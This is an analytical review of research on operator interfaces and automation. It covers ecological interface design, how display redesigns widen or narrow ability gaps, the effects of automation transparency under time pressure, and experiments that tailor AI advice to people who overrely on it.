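A year after the thesis, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, a more ambitious approach for operators of complex systems, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), it began in process control as a way to help operators cope with complexity and with events that the automation's designers had not anticipated.

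The framework distinguishes three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill level, an operator acts almost automatically, for example by turning a valve until a bar reaches a mark. At the rule level, the operator responds to a familiar sign in a familiar way, such as closing the inlet when a high-water alarm sounds. At the knowledge level, the operator reasons from an understanding of the plant, for example to work out why the water is cooling although the heater is at full power. An ecological display should support all three levels without forcing the operator to work at a higher level than the task requires.

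The designer first analyses the work to find the constraints that determine what can happen. In a process plant, these include the conservation of mass and energy. The article *what does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that Vicente organised the display for DURESS, a simulated process, around mass and energy balances. For a tank of water, the mass balance is

change in volume per second = inflow − outflow

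If 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the volume should rise by 2 litres a second. If it stays constant, the tank may be leaking or a flow sensor may be wrong. An operator with a conventional display would have to find both flows, subtract one from the other, remember the result and compare it with the level over time. A redesigned display could draw the flows as bars, one above the other, next to the rate at which the level is changing. The operator would then see that the inflow bar is longer although the level isn't rising.

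The energy balance connects the flow to the temperature. When water flows steadily through a heater and none of the heat escapes,

temperature rise = heater power ÷ (4.2 × flow)

with power in kilowatts, flow in litres per second and temperature in degrees Celsius. A 63-kilowatt heater warms half a litre a second by 30 degrees. If the operator raises the flow to three-quarters of a litre without changing the heater, the rise falls to 20 degrees. A display of valve settings and temperatures alone contains the relevant facts but leaves the operator to work out that opening the valve cooled the water.

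The same approach can produce a very different-looking display for another job. Amelink and colleagues designed one for pilots based on potential energy, which depends on height, and kinetic energy, which depends on speed. An aircraft that is too low and too fast may have the right total energy, so the pilot can climb and let the speed fall. One that is too low and too slow has too little energy and needs more thrust. Separate dials for height and speed give the same information, but the pilot has to combine the readings to see which correction is needed.

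According to *Designing for Confidence*, ecological design aims to replace activities that use limited mental capacity with ones that use perception and action. If a display achieves this, it should help operators with small working memories most, because they no longer have to keep two flows in mind while looking for a third reading. But the display also shows relationships that a conventional one omits, and operators have to understand those relationships to benefit from them.

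Ecological displays have a good record on average. *Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments that found benefits in process control, intensive care for newborns, network management, aviation and military command. According to *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, Anokhin and colleagues found that such a display reduced errors, reaction times and the load on operators in nuclear power. However, *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reports that many attempts to apply the approach, including some by the people who wrote the article, had led to usability concerns and misconceptions.

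Better average performance with a redesigned display doesn't show which operators benefited. Grouping operators by personality wouldn't show whether the display makes up for a weak ability. A careful operator and a careless one may have equally good working memories, so a display could suit one better than the other without changing the gap between operators of high and low ability.

### Who gains from an ecological display

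In *Making the most of ecological interface design*, Torenvliet, Jamieson and Vicente (2000) examined whether future control rooms would need operators with particular mental characteristics. They used a simulated process plant and ran eight linear regressions to find the strongest predictors of performance. The possible predictors were demographic details, display type, instruction type and scores on two tests of cognitive style, meaning a person's habitual way of thinking.

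The strongest and most consistent result was the interaction between an ecological display and a holist style. Holists tend to look for how everything fits together before they go into detail, while serialists tend to master one part at a time. People with high holist scores who used the ecological display performed best. Torenvliet and colleagues suggest that these people had the relational thinking needed to use the display's information about the plant's functions. In the tank example, a holist might connect the valve, the flow and the falling temperature, while someone else might treat the energy balance as just another gauge.

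The interaction doesn't show that the display harmed anyone. Suppose holists and other operators both score 60 with a conventional display, and holists score 80 with an ecological one. The other operators might score 65, 60 or 50 with the ecological display, and the interaction would have the same sign in all three cases. If they score 65, an employer should adopt the ecological display for everyone. If they score 50, it should keep the conventional display for some operators or find out whether training would help them.

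Consistency across eight regressions is encouraging, since chance results tend not to recur. But it is weaker evidence if the regressions use related measures from the same people, because a chance pattern in one measure will then tend to appear in the others.

It is also unclear whether cognitive style itself made the difference. A cognitive style is a preferred way of approaching problems, which can be useful for one task and unhelpful for another, whereas having more of an ability generally helps. Torenvliet and colleagues describe the holists' advantage as an ability, and it may overlap with fluid intelligence, which predicted performance in Gonzalez's simulated water plant. If people who reason well also tend to get high holist scores, selecting holists would be an indirect way of selecting good reasoners. Researchers could check by giving the same operators a reasoning test and seeing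 whether the holist score still predicts who benefits from the display after controlling for reasoning scores.

Torenvliet and colleagues concluded that if the new display works best for some people, employers could select those people. Salvendy and Stanney concluded nearly the opposite from their menu tasks, that design can overcome differences in ability. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A menu search has a correct path, which a good display can show. Running a plant also requires judging what to do next, and showing the energy balance leaves that judgement to the operator.

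### A chime and a flicker

The redesign in Saqer's dissertation is closer to an operator's job than the file and menu searches, because it was meant to change how people used automation. Saqer added a chime and flicker to the message window in the air defence task to make people look at the window more and so use the automation more. Instead, use of the automation fell, and the average share of fixations on the window didn't increase.

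People didn't look at the messages any more than before, so it is still unclear whether looking leads to use or the decision to use leads to looking. To find out, an experimenter would first need a change that reliably makes people look.

The fall in use is harder to explain, because it happened without a rise in looking. The chime may have irritated people or interrupted their work. It may also have changed when they looked. An operator who checks the window at regular intervals and one who waits for the chime could both direct 12% of their fixations there, but the timing of the chime would determine when the second saw each message. If the chime usually sounded while operators were dealing with a target, they might have put the message off and then forgotten it. Recording how long after each chime people first looked at the window, and what they did next, would help to test this.

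Ability hadn't predicted use of the automation in Saqer's first study, so there was little reason to expect the chime to narrow an ability gap in use, even if it had worked as planned. Ability did predict performance on the main task, but a chime doesn't make that task easier. The operator still has to read the message, remember the enemy's position and find it among the drones. A redesign meant to make those steps easier would plot the position on the map as soon as the message arrives.

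### When a display narrows the gap

Taken together, the experiments suggest a condition. A display narrows the gap when it removes a mental step that takes a scarce ability, and it can widen the gap when people need ability to use what it adds. Most redesigns do some of both, so the outcome depends on the balance:

new gap = old gap − difference in time saved + difference in time spent using the display

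Each difference is the low scorers' time minus the high scorers' time.

Suppose a task consists of routine work that takes every operator 60 seconds, plus a step in which the operator pictures a layout. High scorers need 20 seconds for that step and low scorers need 60. The table shows how four imaginary displays would change each group's total time.

| Display | High scorers | Low scorers | Gap |
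|--|--|--|--|
| Old display | 80 seconds | 120 seconds | 40 |
| A: removes the picturing step but takes everyone 5 seconds to read | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| B: halves the picturing step and takes no time to read | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| C: halves the picturing step but takes high scorers 5 seconds to read and low scorers 25 | 75 | 115 | 40 |
| D: saves everyone 20 seconds of routine work but takes high scorers 5 seconds to read and low scorers 15 | 65 | 115 | 50 |

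Display A has roughly the effect that Salvendy and Stanney hoped the graphical layout would have. Display C helps both groups but doesn't narrow the gap in seconds, because reading it takes up most of the time it saves low scorers. Something similar may have happened with Vicente's partial map. Display D makes everyone faster but widens the gap, as an ecological display might if some operators found it much easier to interpret than others did.

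A display that widens the gap can still be worth adopting. High scorers finish 15 seconds sooner with D than with the old display, and low scorers finish 5 seconds sooner. If the operators work separately and have no deadline, D is an improvement. If every operator has to finish within 100 seconds, D doesn't change who succeeds, while A and B let the low scorers finish in time. Under time pressure, designers should therefore count the time a display takes to read as well as the thinking it saves.

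A well-designed display may help operators who have little time to read it. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* cites an experiment in which Lee and colleagues tested an ecological display for driver assistance. When participants could view a traffic situation only briefly, they understood it more quickly with this display than with a conventional one. The result doesn't show whether the display helped weaker drivers more than stronger ones.

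Practice could also affect the gap. If low scorers eventually learned to read display C in 5 seconds, their total would fall to 95 seconds and the gap would halve. An experiment that tests a display on the day it is introduced would not detect this, and might lead a designer to abandon a display that would have narrowed the gap after a month. But practice may not always have this effect, since Jipp found that additional information placed more demand on working memory late in learning.

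The condition also fits the convoy experiment, where RoboLeader's route planning brought the situation awareness of people with low spatial ability close to that of the others. Unlike a display, however, an agent such as RoboLeader takes over part of the operator's job.

Researchers need to identify which step a display removes and predict the outcome before they test it. Otherwise, they could make the condition fit almost any result by choosing the step afterwards. They could say that the display replaced the scarce ability if the gap narrowed, or that reading the display took ability if it didn't. Vicente's first experiment is an example of how to begin, because the command records showed, before there was any new interface to test, that people were getting lost.

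The targeting task, in which operators can check a table of distances against a grid, would suit such an experiment. A new display could draw lines between the units in the pairs that the aid lists, and between their closest rivals. The lines would join the units' actual positions, so their lengths would be right even when the table's distances were wrong. If people with small working memories miss bad advice because they have to remember distances, the lines should narrow the gap on trials with wrong advice. If the main problem is that people with poor attention control click the top row out of habit, the lines should make little difference to them.

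Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the menu study. Suppose everyone uses both displays, and the true correlation between working memory and improvement is −0.30, so people with less working memory tend to improve more. With perfect measurement, 85 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. But improvement is the difference between two noisy scores. If the memory test has a reliability of 0.6 and the improvement score has a reliability of 0.5, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of only about −0.16, and they would need almost 290 people for the same chance of detecting it.

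## Showing the automation's reasoning to operators short of time

The redesigned displays in the previous section mostly made the operator's own task easier to see. A transparent display adds information about the automation so that the operator can judge whether to follow it. This could help under time pressure because working out the software's reasons takes time, but so does reading an explanation. Transparency usually improves decisions on average, but it has not made up for a short deadline. In the one experiment here that tested ability, only people with better attention control benefited from transparency.

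### One recommendation at three levels of transparency

Much of the evidence comes from the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, in which people choose the better of two vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path.

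Suppose travel time counts for 80% of a mission. Vehicle 1 has a travel time score of 20 and vehicle 2 has 24. Rain on vehicle 1's path adds 6, so its true score is 26 and vehicle 2 is the better choice. The software overlooks the rain and recommends vehicle 1. The table combines the levels of transparency that the group used in different experiments.

| Transparency | What the screen shows besides the recommendation | In this example |
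|--|--|--|
| Low | How much weight the software gives each score | A large row for travel time |
| Medium | Also the final scores, as bars | Bars of 20 and 24 |
| High | Also how the software calculated each score | Bars of 20 and 24, with no rain symbol above the first |

These levels roughly follow a widely used model that starts with the automation's goals, then adds its reasons and finally the outcomes it expects. With medium transparency, the operator can catch the mistake by seeing the rain on the map, adding 6 to 20 and noticing that the bar is too short. With high transparency, the operator still has to see the rain on the map, but can then catch the mistake without arithmetic by noticing that the symbol is missing.

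Advice can be right even when it contains a mistake. If the rain had added only 2, vehicle 1 would still have been the better choice. The researchers included harmless errors like this so that participants couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted one.

An interface can also show how confident the system is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes uncertainty as part of the model's highest level, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment that varied it separately. The 131 students had up to 25 seconds for each mission. About half also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%.

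High transparency led students to accept more correct advice, decide faster and report lower workload, but it did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. The confidence labels had no overall benefit. When the software was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, took longer and reported higher workload.

The arithmetic helps to explain why general suspicion doesn't improve results. Out of 50 recommendations made with 60% confidence, 30 are right and 20 are wrong. Someone who rejects an extra tenth of both kinds catches 2 more mistakes but throws away 3 more good recommendations. A low-confidence label is useful if it prompts a successful check, but the students may not have had the time or skill for one. The label might be more useful when operators divide their time among several recommendations, because they could use time saved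 on one for another, but in this study each mission had its own time limit.

A recommendation may discourage checking. In the experiment that switched recommendations on and off, Gegoff and colleagues gave 142 students up to 60 seconds per mission. When the software made no recommendation, the students were better at telling whether its information was accurate. But the extra information significantly improved their choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation, so noticing that a figure is wrong is evidently a different skill from knowing which vehicle to send.

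### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency protects people from the effects of time pressure. Participants in their version of the vehicle task had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, with lower or higher transparency. The shorter limit made them use the automation less accurately and report a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

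*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency did not change workload or slow people's decisions in this earlier experiment. It made them more inclined to agree with the software, and most of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct advice.

An overall benefit of transparency is compatible with several patterns. The table shows three of them, with invented percentages of correct decisions.

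| Pattern | 25 seconds, lower → higher transparency | 12 seconds, lower → higher transparency |
|--|--|--|
| Equal help at both limits | 80 → 86 | 70 → 76 |
| More help when rushed | 80 → 86 | 70 → 82 |
| Less help when rushed | 80 → 86 | 70 → 72 |

Only the second pattern would mean that transparency offsets time pressure, because the shorter limit then reduces performance by 4 points instead of 10. Tatasciore and Loft's findings fit the first pattern best, but they don't prove that transparency helped equally at both limits, since an experiment can easily miss a moderate difference between two benefits. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information, which would be consistent with the third pattern. In the first pattern, a rushed operator with higher transparency still does worse than an unhurried one with lower transparency,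 so adding an explanation wouldn't justify a shorter deadline.

Twelve seconds might be too short for a full check. In the group's later versions of the task, each mission has three weights, six vehicle scores and four conditions on the map. An operator who reads all 13 items has just under two seconds for each with a 25-second limit, and less than one second with a 12-second limit, even without spending any time comparing them. Some missions need only a few of the items, but the operator has to work out which ones.

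A half-read explanation may also mislead. In the example above, the high-transparency screen puts a green border around vehicle 1's travel time bar because the software considers it better. An operator who sees the border but runs out of time before checking the map has seen only a reason to agree with the wrong advice. This could contribute to the greater tendency to agree, though the experiments did not test this directly. Recording where people looked before each decision would show whether those who accepted wrong advice had looked at the border but not at the rain.

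A second task can also leave operators little time for checking. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that transparency did not make up for the negative effects of multitasking either.

### What 17 experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency, about half of them in military settings. Transparency generally helped people who responded to recommendations or supervised automation, usually without increasing their workload. The results were less clear for people who only monitored it.

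Only two studies found higher workload, and neither result is strong evidence of mental overload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, which may show extra effort or that there was more to read. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, and the researchers suspected that participants had counted the additional reading as physical work.

The review found no study in which transparency reduced the accuracy of decisions. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people became worse at telling correct advice from wrong. Transparency therefore helps on average, but not necessarily in every display.

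Evidence on comprehension is thinner. Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, with results ranging from an improvement to no effect. One reason is that the displays added different kinds of information. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, awareness improved when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when the feedback covered only what had failed. In another study, a robot that already reported turning to avoid an obstacle added that this was to prevent a collision. Awareness didn't improve, perhaps because people had already guessed the reason.

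The measures also differed. One study found that awareness improved when it was tested by freezing the simulation and asking participants questions, but not when participants rated their own awareness. Such ratings may mainly reflect confidence, so the first result deserves more weight.

Where the information appears may also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment used separate displays to show what plant-wide automation was doing. Operators' awareness and workload didn't change, and they detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, while the extra displays distracted them. Placing an explanation next to the equipment it concerns might avoid this.

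Small samples would produce mixed findings even if transparency always worked. Suppose each experiment tests 30 people with and without transparency, and the true average improvement in awareness is 0.4 times the standard deviation of people's individual changes. Each experiment would have about a 56% chance of finding a significant improvement, so nine experiments would be expected to produce about five significant improvements and four findings of no significant effect. The samples in the review ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task.

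A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues pooled effect sizes, which is more informative than counting significant results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that it found transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and increased situation awareness. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

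### Army aviators and automation that takes over tasks

A US Army study appears to contradict this favourable record. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software could take over any of these tasks and do it roughly as well as a novice.

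Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handover method. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would take over a task or return it. It also gave the aviator some control over how the software made these decisions. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each task. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the software made the change itself and the aviator couldn't prevent it.

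The software estimated workload from the combination of tasks in progress, so it was measuring task load. A system that adjusted to ability would also need information about the person.

The main averages were as follows. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
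| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Time spent watching the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The published figures don't support Vogl and colleagues' conclusion that transparency increased the aviators' workload, which they based on an analysis combining ratings, performance and bodily measures. The aviators' workload ratings hardly differed between displays. Of the separate measures, only multitasking efficiency and performance on the warning lights differed significantly. The researchers had reversed the sign of both so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the signs restored, both averages are better for the transparent display, with multitasking efficiency at about 0.80 compared with 0.63.

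The situation awareness results have a similar problem. With opaque displays, comprehension was higher, at 0.78 on average compared with 0.70, but anticipation was far lower, at 0.29 compared with 0.63. Yet the report concludes that opaque displays improved both. Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong, and until the researchers resolve this, the study is a poor basis for hiding the automation's reasoning from pilots.

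The findings on handover are more consistent. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover. This advantage may partly reflect pilots' memory of their own actions, because one comprehension question asked which tasks the software had taken over during the previous round, and pilots who made those decisions themselves can answer it more easily. The advantage still matters, because a pilot who doesn't know which tasks are automated may leave one unattended. However, perception scores were lower with voluntary handover.

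Vogl and colleagues also report that aviators trusted the automation more when they handed over the task voluntarily, and that transparency had no significant effect on trust. Answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between conditions. The evidence for greater trust comes mainly from eye tracking, which showed that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task after they had agreed to automate it. Watching less may indicate trust, but it could also be a mistake, because the software was right only about 80% of the time.

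The researchers recommend opaque displays during demanding flight, with explanations available on request. In the vehicle task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose when to see an explanation used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. They chose high transparency on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. This result isn't decisive, because high transparency didn't improve accuracy in that experiment even when everyone had to see it. High transparency did improve accuracy in an analysis that pooled the group's experiments.

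### Who benefits from the added information

Explanations plausibly burden operators with little spare capacity the most, because scanning and reading a new panel uses the same attention as the main task. An operator with good attention control can glance at the relevant bar, compare it with the map and return to work, while one with poor attention control may read too much, lose track of the main task or look only at the recommendation. Time pressure would make this worse by leaving less time for a slow or unnecessary look.

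Operators without an explanation have to work out the automation's reasons for themselves. Vogl and colleagues describe how uncertainty about what a system is doing can take attention away from other tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that information in plain view reduces how much people need to hold in working memory. If so, explanations should help weaker operators most, especially when a deadline would prevent them from working out the reasons on their own.

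Most of the evidence in this section doesn't show whether the results depend on operators' ability. Tatasciore and Loft varied the deadline but did not report results by ability. The systematic review compared average effects. Vogl and colleagues measured the aviators' general readiness to trust automation, but used the scores to control for it in the trust results. They did not test memory, attention or spatial ability.

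Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) did measure a relevant ability, attention control, in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*. They gave people automated advice in the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency improved the accuracy of people with higher attention control but did not benefit those with lower attention control. This supports the first argument insofar as people need ability to use an explanation. It doesn't show that explanations harmed people with lower attention control, which would have required a fall in their accuracy.

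If transparency raises accuracy by 10 percentage points for the half of participants with higher attention control and has no effect on the other half, average accuracy rises by 5 points, but the accuracy gap between the two groups widens by 10 points.

Attention control overlaps with fluid intelligence, so it may not be the whole explanation. People who reason well might find it easier to understand how the software calculated a score, however well they control their attention. The cause matters for design because a simpler calculation would help people who can't follow it, while placing the explanation next to the vehicle on the map would help those who look in the wrong place.

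The reported experiment varied transparency but not the time limit, so it does not show how a deadline affects the difference between the two groups. Another experiment could give people with high and low attention control both displays, with 25 and 12 seconds per mission. If the main difficulty is reading the explanation, the shorter limit should reduce the explanation's benefit most for people with low attention control. If working out the automation's reasons without an explanation is harder, those people should benefit more from the explanation at 12 seconds than at 25.

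Such an experiment would need many participants. If 100 people were split evenly among the eight combinations of ability, display and deadline, and their accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Testing everyone with both displays and both deadlines would reduce the margin if each person's scores were reasonably consistent across conditions.

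## Fitting AI advice to the user under time pressure

Showing every operator an explanation helps some and not others. A system could instead choose, for each person and each decision, whether and when to give advice. Researchers at Harvard University have tested this idea in online experiments. Their systems improved the decisions of people who tend to follow bad advice, but much of the benefit seems to have come from hiding wrong advice, which helps other people too.

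### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked people to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien is a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms and a set of rules. For example, one rule is that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and another is that low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. For some aliens, a second medicine also works but treats fewer symptoms, and choosing it earns half a point instead of one.

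A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a reason, such as low blood pressure. Participants received no advice, advice first (with the puzzle), advice after (once they had answered, with the option to change their answer) or a random mix of the three.

The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once people had worked with the timers, they kept up the faster pace without them. The second experiment therefore kept each of its 316 participants in one condition for 20 minutes. One group saw a clock for the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but participants could keep working after that.

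| Assistance | Accuracy, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

With timers, accuracy was 15 points lower among people working alone, but at most 3 points lower among people with advice. Timed people who saw the advice first were faster than those given other kinds of help, and about as accurate. Seeing it first also led them to follow more bad advice, which supports the claim that people rely more on automation when rushed, at least when they get the advice before thinking about the problem.

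### How to calculate an overreliance rate

The last column of the table counts only the puzzles on which the AI did not recommend the best medicine:

overreliance rate = times the person gave the AI's answer ÷ times the AI's answer was not the best

Suppose a participant gets advice on 20 puzzles, and the AI recommends the best medicine on 12, a weaker one on 4 and a wrong one on 4. The participant's answers match three of the weaker recommendations and one of the wrong ones, so the rate is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 4), or 50%. Someone who matched one weaker recommendation and three wrong ones would have the same rate, despite choosing more medicines that don't work.

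Swaroop and colleagues labelled the half of participants with the higher rates of overreliance "overreliers". Half of any group would get this label, however careful the group was. The label was also only moderately stable. The published statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same half from the first ten minutes to the next ten, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Among people who received the random mix under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with advice first and 70% with advice after, but the second took them longer. On easy puzzles, they were faster with advice first and about as accurate. Non-overreliers were generally as accurate with advice first as with advice after, and on hard puzzles they were faster with advice first. It would therefore make sense to slow down only the people who need it. But this comparison was exploratory and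 included only about 45 people in total.

### Finding overreliers with two questions

Calculating a user's overreliance rate requires the right answers, which are usually unavailable in a real system. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, therefore inserted probe questions, which were puzzles that had a known answer and came with deliberately wrong advice. A person who accepts the wrong medicine on a probe probably accepts other bad advice as well.

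In the first experiment, 147 people worked on puzzles for ten minutes, and every fourth puzzle was a probe. Easy probes separated the two halves better than hard ones, probably because even careful people follow wrong advice when a puzzle is hard. Two easy probes with the advice given afterwards were enough to classify 92% of people correctly. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the classification.

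The 92% probably overstates how well the probes predict later behaviour. The researchers defined overreliers by all their answers in the first ten minutes, including answers to the probes, so the probe answers were partly used to predict themselves. Each participant also saw only one of four kinds of probe, so the figure may come from fewer than 40 people. In the 2024 study, even a full ten minutes of answers placed only about two-thirds of people in the correct half for the next ten minutes.

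The second experiment, with 526 people, used two such probes, which took about six minutes. The system then chose the assistance by a rule that the researchers had derived from the 2024 data:

| Person | AI's medicine works | AI's medicine is wrong |
|--|--|--|
| Overrelier | Advice first | No advice |
| Non-overrelier, easy puzzle | Advice after | Advice first |
| Non-overrelier, hard puzzle | Advice first | Advice first |

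The idea behind showing wrong advice to non-overreliers is that they can check it quickly, and that checking it solves part of the puzzle for them.

Other participants always got advice first, got a random mix of assistance, or got assistance under a "swapped" rule, which gave each half the assistance meant for the other. The next table shows accuracy, in points above or below the AI's own score, and seconds per puzzle.

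| Rule | Overreliers | Non-overreliers | Everyone |
|--|--|--|--|
| Personalised | +3, 32.5 s | +5, 50.6 s | +4, 42.2 s |
| Swapped | −3, 37.5 s | +8, 39.8 s | +3, 38.7 s |
| Advice always first | −3, 31.0 s | +9, 43.5 s | +4, 38.1 s |
| Random mix | −10, 39.1 s | +9, 48.6 s | 0, 44.1 s |

Personalising made overreliers more accurate than any of the alternatives. They scored 6 points higher than when advice always came first, and took about as long. Personalising didn't significantly change the accuracy of non-overreliers, who took 7 seconds longer per puzzle than when advice always came first. Across all users, it neither significantly improved accuracy nor saved time.

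The swapped rule gave non-overreliers the overreliers' assistance, which never includes wrong advice. They were 11 seconds faster with it than with the rule designed for them, and at least as accurate. In this experiment, Swaroop and colleagues found a good way to help overreliers but no benefit from treating the other half differently, so giving everyone the overreliers' rule would probably have worked better than personalising.

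### Early advice shapes later habits

Non-overreliers may have done poorly with their own rule because they had too little time to learn how to use the advice. In the first 2025 experiment, everyone had a random mix for ten minutes. Over the next ten minutes, non-overreliers followed 58% of the weaker recommendations but only 22% of the wrong ones. This pattern would be expected if they checked whether the suggested medicine worked and, if it did, didn't look for a better one.

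In the second experiment, the assistance changed after about six minutes. Non-overreliers who moved to the personalised rule then followed 41% of wrong advice, compared with 18% among those who stayed with the random mix. Some checked the advice, some accepted it and some ignored it, which made them much slower.

Both comparisons have confounds. Half of the advice in the random mix came after people had given their own answer, which discourages copying, and the two experiments used different methods to sort people into halves. But both comparisons suggest that people form a habit early and keep it. If so, a label assigned after six minutes could soon be out of date, partly because of the assistance the system chose based on that label.

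Hiding some of the advice may also change how people treat the rest. In the 2024 study, people without timers followed bad advice more often when advice first appeared on only some of the puzzles than when it appeared on all of them. People with timers showed no such difference.

### Rules learned from data

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had a program work out the rule for choosing each person's assistance. It used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that bring the most reward. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) announced the work's journal publication in 2026. The experiments had no time pressure, so they provide evidence about fitting assistance to each person but not about deadlines.

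Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as yoga and pilates versus running and rope skipping for someone who wanted to be more flexible. They saw either no advice, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The program chose among these based on the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, how well the participant had done on that topic, how much the participant knew at the start, and the participant's need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard, measured here with four questions). With four topics and two levels of each other factor, there were 64 possible situations.

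The program learned from 142 people who had made 24 decisions each with varied assistance. For every combination of situation and assistance, it kept a value and updated it after each decision:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in the next situation − old value)

When the goal was accuracy, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and the discount was zero, so each value moved towards the share of correct answers. If people in some situation were right 9 times out of 13 without advice and 5 out of 13 with a recommendation, the program would learn to give no advice there. Each combination had about 13 decisions on average (142 × 24 ÷ 256), so many of the program's closer choices must have depended on luck.

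Even so, in experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate with the learned rules than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. Harvard SEAS reports that person and AI together often outperformed either alone. The manuscript reports this result for people with high need for cognition in the first experiment and for people with low need for cognition in the second.

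Need for cognition had little to do with the gain in accuracy. The rules for the two groups did not differ significantly, and they worked largely by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not test either group with the other group's rule, so the experiments can't show whether matching rules to people helped.

The two groups' rules did differ when the program was rewarded for teaching people the task, measured by their correct answers on later questions without advice. For people with low need for cognition, the program often gave only explanations. In the first experiment, these people learned more with the teaching rule than with the accuracy rule, but the second experiment did not replicate this.

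People with a high need for cognition pressed the button for advice 52% of the time, compared with 21% for those with a low need for cognition. Help given only on request may therefore not reach people who would rather not think hard about a problem, just as some of the hurried strike planners forgot to ask for it.

### Overreliance is not a lack of ability

An overreliance rate describes what a person did with one AI on one task. It may reflect ability, but also effort, trust or a deliberate choice to save time. In both 2025 experiments, overreliers reported putting in less effort and feeling that they had less choice about doing the task. Personality did not reliably identify overreliers, who had significantly lower need for cognition in the first experiment but not in the second.

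Following the AI could be sensible, since people working alone under time pressure scored 51%, while the AI scored 70%. Overreliers also work faster. With advice always first, they would earn about 26 points in 20 minutes (0.67 × 1,200 ÷ 31.0), compared with about 22 for non-overreliers (0.79 × 1,200 ÷ 43.5). Their approach is better if only the total counts, but worse if a wrong medicine can kill, because more of their answers are wrong.

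Lack of effort doesn't explain all overreliance. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, which suggests that they were thinking about the explanations. But the explanations alone misled them more often when the AI was wrong.

None of these experiments tested memory, attention control or spatial ability. The closest evidence comes from the targeting experiments, whose results conflict on whether people with less working memory are more easily misled by wrong advice. So it would be a mistake to use probe questions as a quick ability test, or to assume that an operator with a good memory won't rely too much on the advice.

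### When personalising is worth the trouble

In both lines of research, the experimenters had written the answers, so the system could always identify wrong advice. A real system can only estimate its uncertainty, so it will hide some good advice and show some bad. This weakens the case for hiding advice, though it could strengthen the case for personalising it.

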